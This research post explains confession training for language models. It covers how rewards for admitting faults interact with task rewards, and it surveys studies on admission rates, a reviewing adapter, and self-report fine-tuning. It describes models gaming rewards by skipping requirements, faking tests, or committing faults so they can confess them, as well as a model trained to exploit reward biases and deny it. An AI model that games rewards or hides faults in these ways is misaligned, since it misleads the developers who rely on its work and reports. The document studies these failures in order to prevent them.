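The model skips a requirement once w exceeds 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29. Faking a test beats doing the job properly once w exceeds about 1.3, though skipping one requirement remains the best choice until w exceeds about 13. Every confession in the table is true, so a stricter check on honesty wouldn't help. If the judge also gave a bonus for each fault the model admitted, the model would have a reason to commit several. Saunders's agent responds to the same kind of incentive when it performs a bad action once so that it can explain what is wrong with it.

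The distortion would disappear if a truthful confession had the same expected score whatever the model had done. A developer can do this by having the model write several confessions about each answer and subtracting their average score from each confession's score. The confession part of the reward then averages zero for every answer, so only the task reward affects which answer is best. This takes extra computing time, and it is simpler to use the confession reward to train only the confession, not the answer.

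### Giving each text its own credit

Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, then make the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. Suppose the model attempts the repair twice. In one attempt it meets every requirement, but the judge wrongly rejects its confession. In the other it skips a requirement, and the judge accepts its confession.

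| | Met every requirement | Skipped one |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Confession reward | 0 | 1 |
| Push on the answer if the rewards are added at w = 0.5 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Push on the answer with separate credit | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Push on the confession with separate credit | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Adding the rewards gives totals of 1.0 and 1.4, so training makes the worse answer more likely. With separate credit, only the task reward determines which answer training favors, so the better answer becomes more likely regardless of w.

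In the last row, training has instead discouraged a true statement that the work was complete. If this happens often, and the judge also tends to accept false admissions, the model may learn to confess to faults it didn't commit, even though its repairs are as good as before. This doesn't seem to have happened in the word-count experiment, where confessions about compliant answers were highly accurate.

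*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) describes a method that separates credit for answers and for analyses of how confident the model should be. The reward for the answer is

βF + a,

where a is the score for the answer itself. F is 1 if every part of the response is present and readable, and 0 otherwise, and β is the weight of this formatting bonus. The confidence analysis has its own reward. The training program rescales each reward separately and applies it only to its own part of the text.

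Even here, the answer's reward still depends slightly on the report, because the answer loses the formatting bonus if the confidence section is missing or unreadable. If the response has a length limit, a model could gain by choosing a shorter solution that leaves room for the report. The bonus doesn't otherwise favour answers that are easy to report on, but effects like this are why developers need to check every term in the answer's reward, not just the main one.

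Separate credit made a large difference in the HotpotQA experiments by Damani and colleagues. The calibration reward alone destroyed accuracy when it applied to the whole response, but lowered it by only about one percentage point when it applied just to the confidence report. The same weights produced the answers and the reports, so sharing weights did little harm there.

### What shared weights can carry over

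Separate credit doesn't prevent every effect of confession training on answers, because changing the weights to improve one text can also change the other. For a small training step, the log-probability of an answer changes by about

η · A · (gₐ · g_c).

Here η is the size of the step and A is how far the confession scored above average. The vectors gₐ and g_c are the directions to move the weights to make the answer and the confession, respectively, more likely. If they are similar, rewarding the confession also makes the answer more likely. If they are opposed, the answer becomes less likely, and if they are at right angles, its probability hardly changes.

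This side effect doesn't inherently favor answers that are easy to confess. It could improve the answers if a model that learns to check requirements for its confession also starts checking them while it writes the answer. But it could make them worse if the weights that help the model describe a skipped requirement also make it more likely to skip one. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring the answers.

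Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how rewards for answers affect reports. Their main task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines four numbers to reach a target. They first used examples to teach a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to admit when an attempt had failed. They then trained it with a reward for solving the puzzle and none for admitting failure.

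The researchers repeated this training 20 times. The models solved between 34.0% and 49.0% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 25.7% to 90.3%. When the researchers changed only how the hardware divided up the work, which affects the calculations only through tiny rounding differences, the admission rate still ranged from 18.6% to 84.8%.

One possible cause is that the task reward also applied to the text of the report. Suppose the model solves a puzzle in three of eight attempts. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.375, so each failed attempt scores 0.375 below average. Training then makes everything in the failed attempts less likely, including the sentence admitting failure. Successful attempts contain no such sentence, so rewarding them doesn't offset this effect.

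Feng and colleagues found this unfavourable effect in all 517 relevant groups of attempts. In a pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the report from the task reward raised the admission rate by 19 percentage points on average. But follow-up experiments with up to 20 pairs did not show that shielding reliably makes the rate more consistent between runs. Separate credit can help protect reports from task rewards, but it doesn't explain or remove most of the variation between runs.

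Another of their experiments suggests that rewarding confessions directly could make them more consistent. They trained the model on examples that sometimes contained the phrase "Thanks for the question," with nothing in the prompt indicating when to use it. After reinforcement learning, the frequency of the phrase ranged from 0 to 90% between runs. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Confession training also gives the model a clear cue, the request for a report, but an honest report is much harder to produce than a fixed phrase.

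Feng and colleagues also tried to preserve the model's reporting by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed attempts. The admission rate became much more consistent. However, the models with 1.5 billion parameters solved fewer puzzles, while those with 7 billion solved slightly more. The penalty applied to the whole failed response, so it may have hindered the search for solutions as well as protecting the report.

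Because admission rates vary so much, comparing one model trained with a confession reward to one trained without it would reveal little about the effect on honesty. The solve rate varied only about a quarter as much, so a large effect on the answers would be easier to detect. But the solve rate still varied by 15 percentage points, so detecting a loss of two or three points would take many runs.

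### An adapter that is off while the model answers

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) point out that confession training changes the weights a model uses for normal work, so it could in theory make that work worse. They instead trained an adapter that is on only while the model reviews its answers. The system then deletes the review from the conversation so that it can't influence later answers.

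The test used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward and to deny doing so. For example, the model would mention a country's population even when this was irrelevant. The table shows the results for the best version of the method.

| Reviewer | Exploiting responses caught | Normal responses cleared |
|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
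| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

Ordinary Llama could look for odd features in the text but had never learned the invented biases. The model with the adapter often described these biases in its reviews, which suggests it was using knowledge from its own training. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. They didn't need to measure whether the answers changed, because the adapter cannot affect text written while it is off.

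The adapter avoids the spillover but may be less convenient, because its most accurate version has to process the whole conversation again before writing its review. Another version saves computation by reusing the calculations from the original answer, but its average accuracy on the two kinds of response was 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, compared with 96.0% for the most accurate version.

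### Learning to confess from examples of mistakes

Researchers have also trained models on written examples of confessions, without a reward. In self-report fine-tuning, each example is a conversation in which an assistant answers a factual question, incorrectly in half the cases. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly.

*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) found that this also taught models to reveal hidden objectives in quite different tasks. Interrogating these models gave an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 would mean no missed objectives and no false alarms. The original model lied under the same questioning and scored 0. A rise from 0 is stronger evidence of increased honesty than a gain for a model that already confessed well, but the score measures only what the models report.

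In a 2026 study of GPT-4.1, Chaurasia, Tan and Li also measured the answers. They compared training conversations containing wrong answers that the model never gave on its own with conversations containing the model's own mistakes. They then tested the trained models on new factual questions that the original model could answer correctly.

| Training | Wrong answers on the new questions |
|---|---|
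| None | 9% |
| Confessing the model's own mistakes | 11% |
| Confessing wrong answers from another source | 48% |
| The original self-report recipe | 43% |

The original model's reported error rate was essentially zero, as would be expected from how the researchers chose the questions. In the two versions with large losses, the model became more willing to confess and much less accurate.

No reward encouraged the model to make mistakes so that it could confess them, although the result looks as if it had learned to do so. Chaurasia and colleagues attribute the loss to training the model on the wrong first answers themselves. They say the method doesn't work without this training, and conclude that it is suitable for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use. A developer could therefore train a copy, question it, and deploy the original.

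Training on the model's own mistakes largely preserved accuracy but taught a weaker kind of honesty. In one test, the model was instructed to defend an answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on outside mistakes confessed to wrong answers 48 percentage points more often than it falsely confessed to correct ones. The difference was only 5 points for the model trained on its own mistakes, about the same as for the original model.

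The researchers couldn't explain why. Training on the model's frequent mistakes produced almost the same results as training on its rare ones. This counts against one possible explanation, that the model doesn't detect its own mistakes and so doesn't learn from them to admit the falsehoods it does detect. Both trained models also rejected wrong answers from another source 89% of the time, so they hadn't learned to reject only their own mistakes. The study used one model and mostly one run of each kind, which weakens the confession results more than the drop in accuracy, because that drop was large and also appeared with the original recipe.

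A model can learn from examples to report on itself without losing accuracy. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) measured both actions and reports, and found that agents learned to flag their own misbehaviour while their behaviour and general abilities stayed much the same.

### From experiments to production training

Barak and colleagues want to include confession training in all of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to develop its models. The confession judge doesn't need an answer key, so the method isn't limited to special safety exercises. A model trained to confess throughout would be less likely to learn that it has to be honest only in such exercises. In January 2026 this was still a plan, and they were waiting to see whether their results would hold at a larger scale.

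At that scale, keeping the rewards separate is also an engineering problem. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses a technical error that affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The error exposed about 8% of the models' chains of thought to the reward function, which Anthropic had not intended. A similar error in confession training could let the score for a confession affect the answer, or the score for an answer affect the confession.

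A developer could also reconnect the two without changing either reward, by using confessions to choose data for later training. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 20 of them faulty, and admits the fault in 15 cases. If the developer discards those 15, 85 answers remain and only 5 are faulty. The data are better overall, but the model didn't confess any of the 5 remaining faults. Training on these answers and their confessions would give the model examples of concealing faults and none of admitting them. The developer can avoid this by correcting the 15 answers with admitted faults for answer training, and using the original versions with their honest confessions only for confession training.
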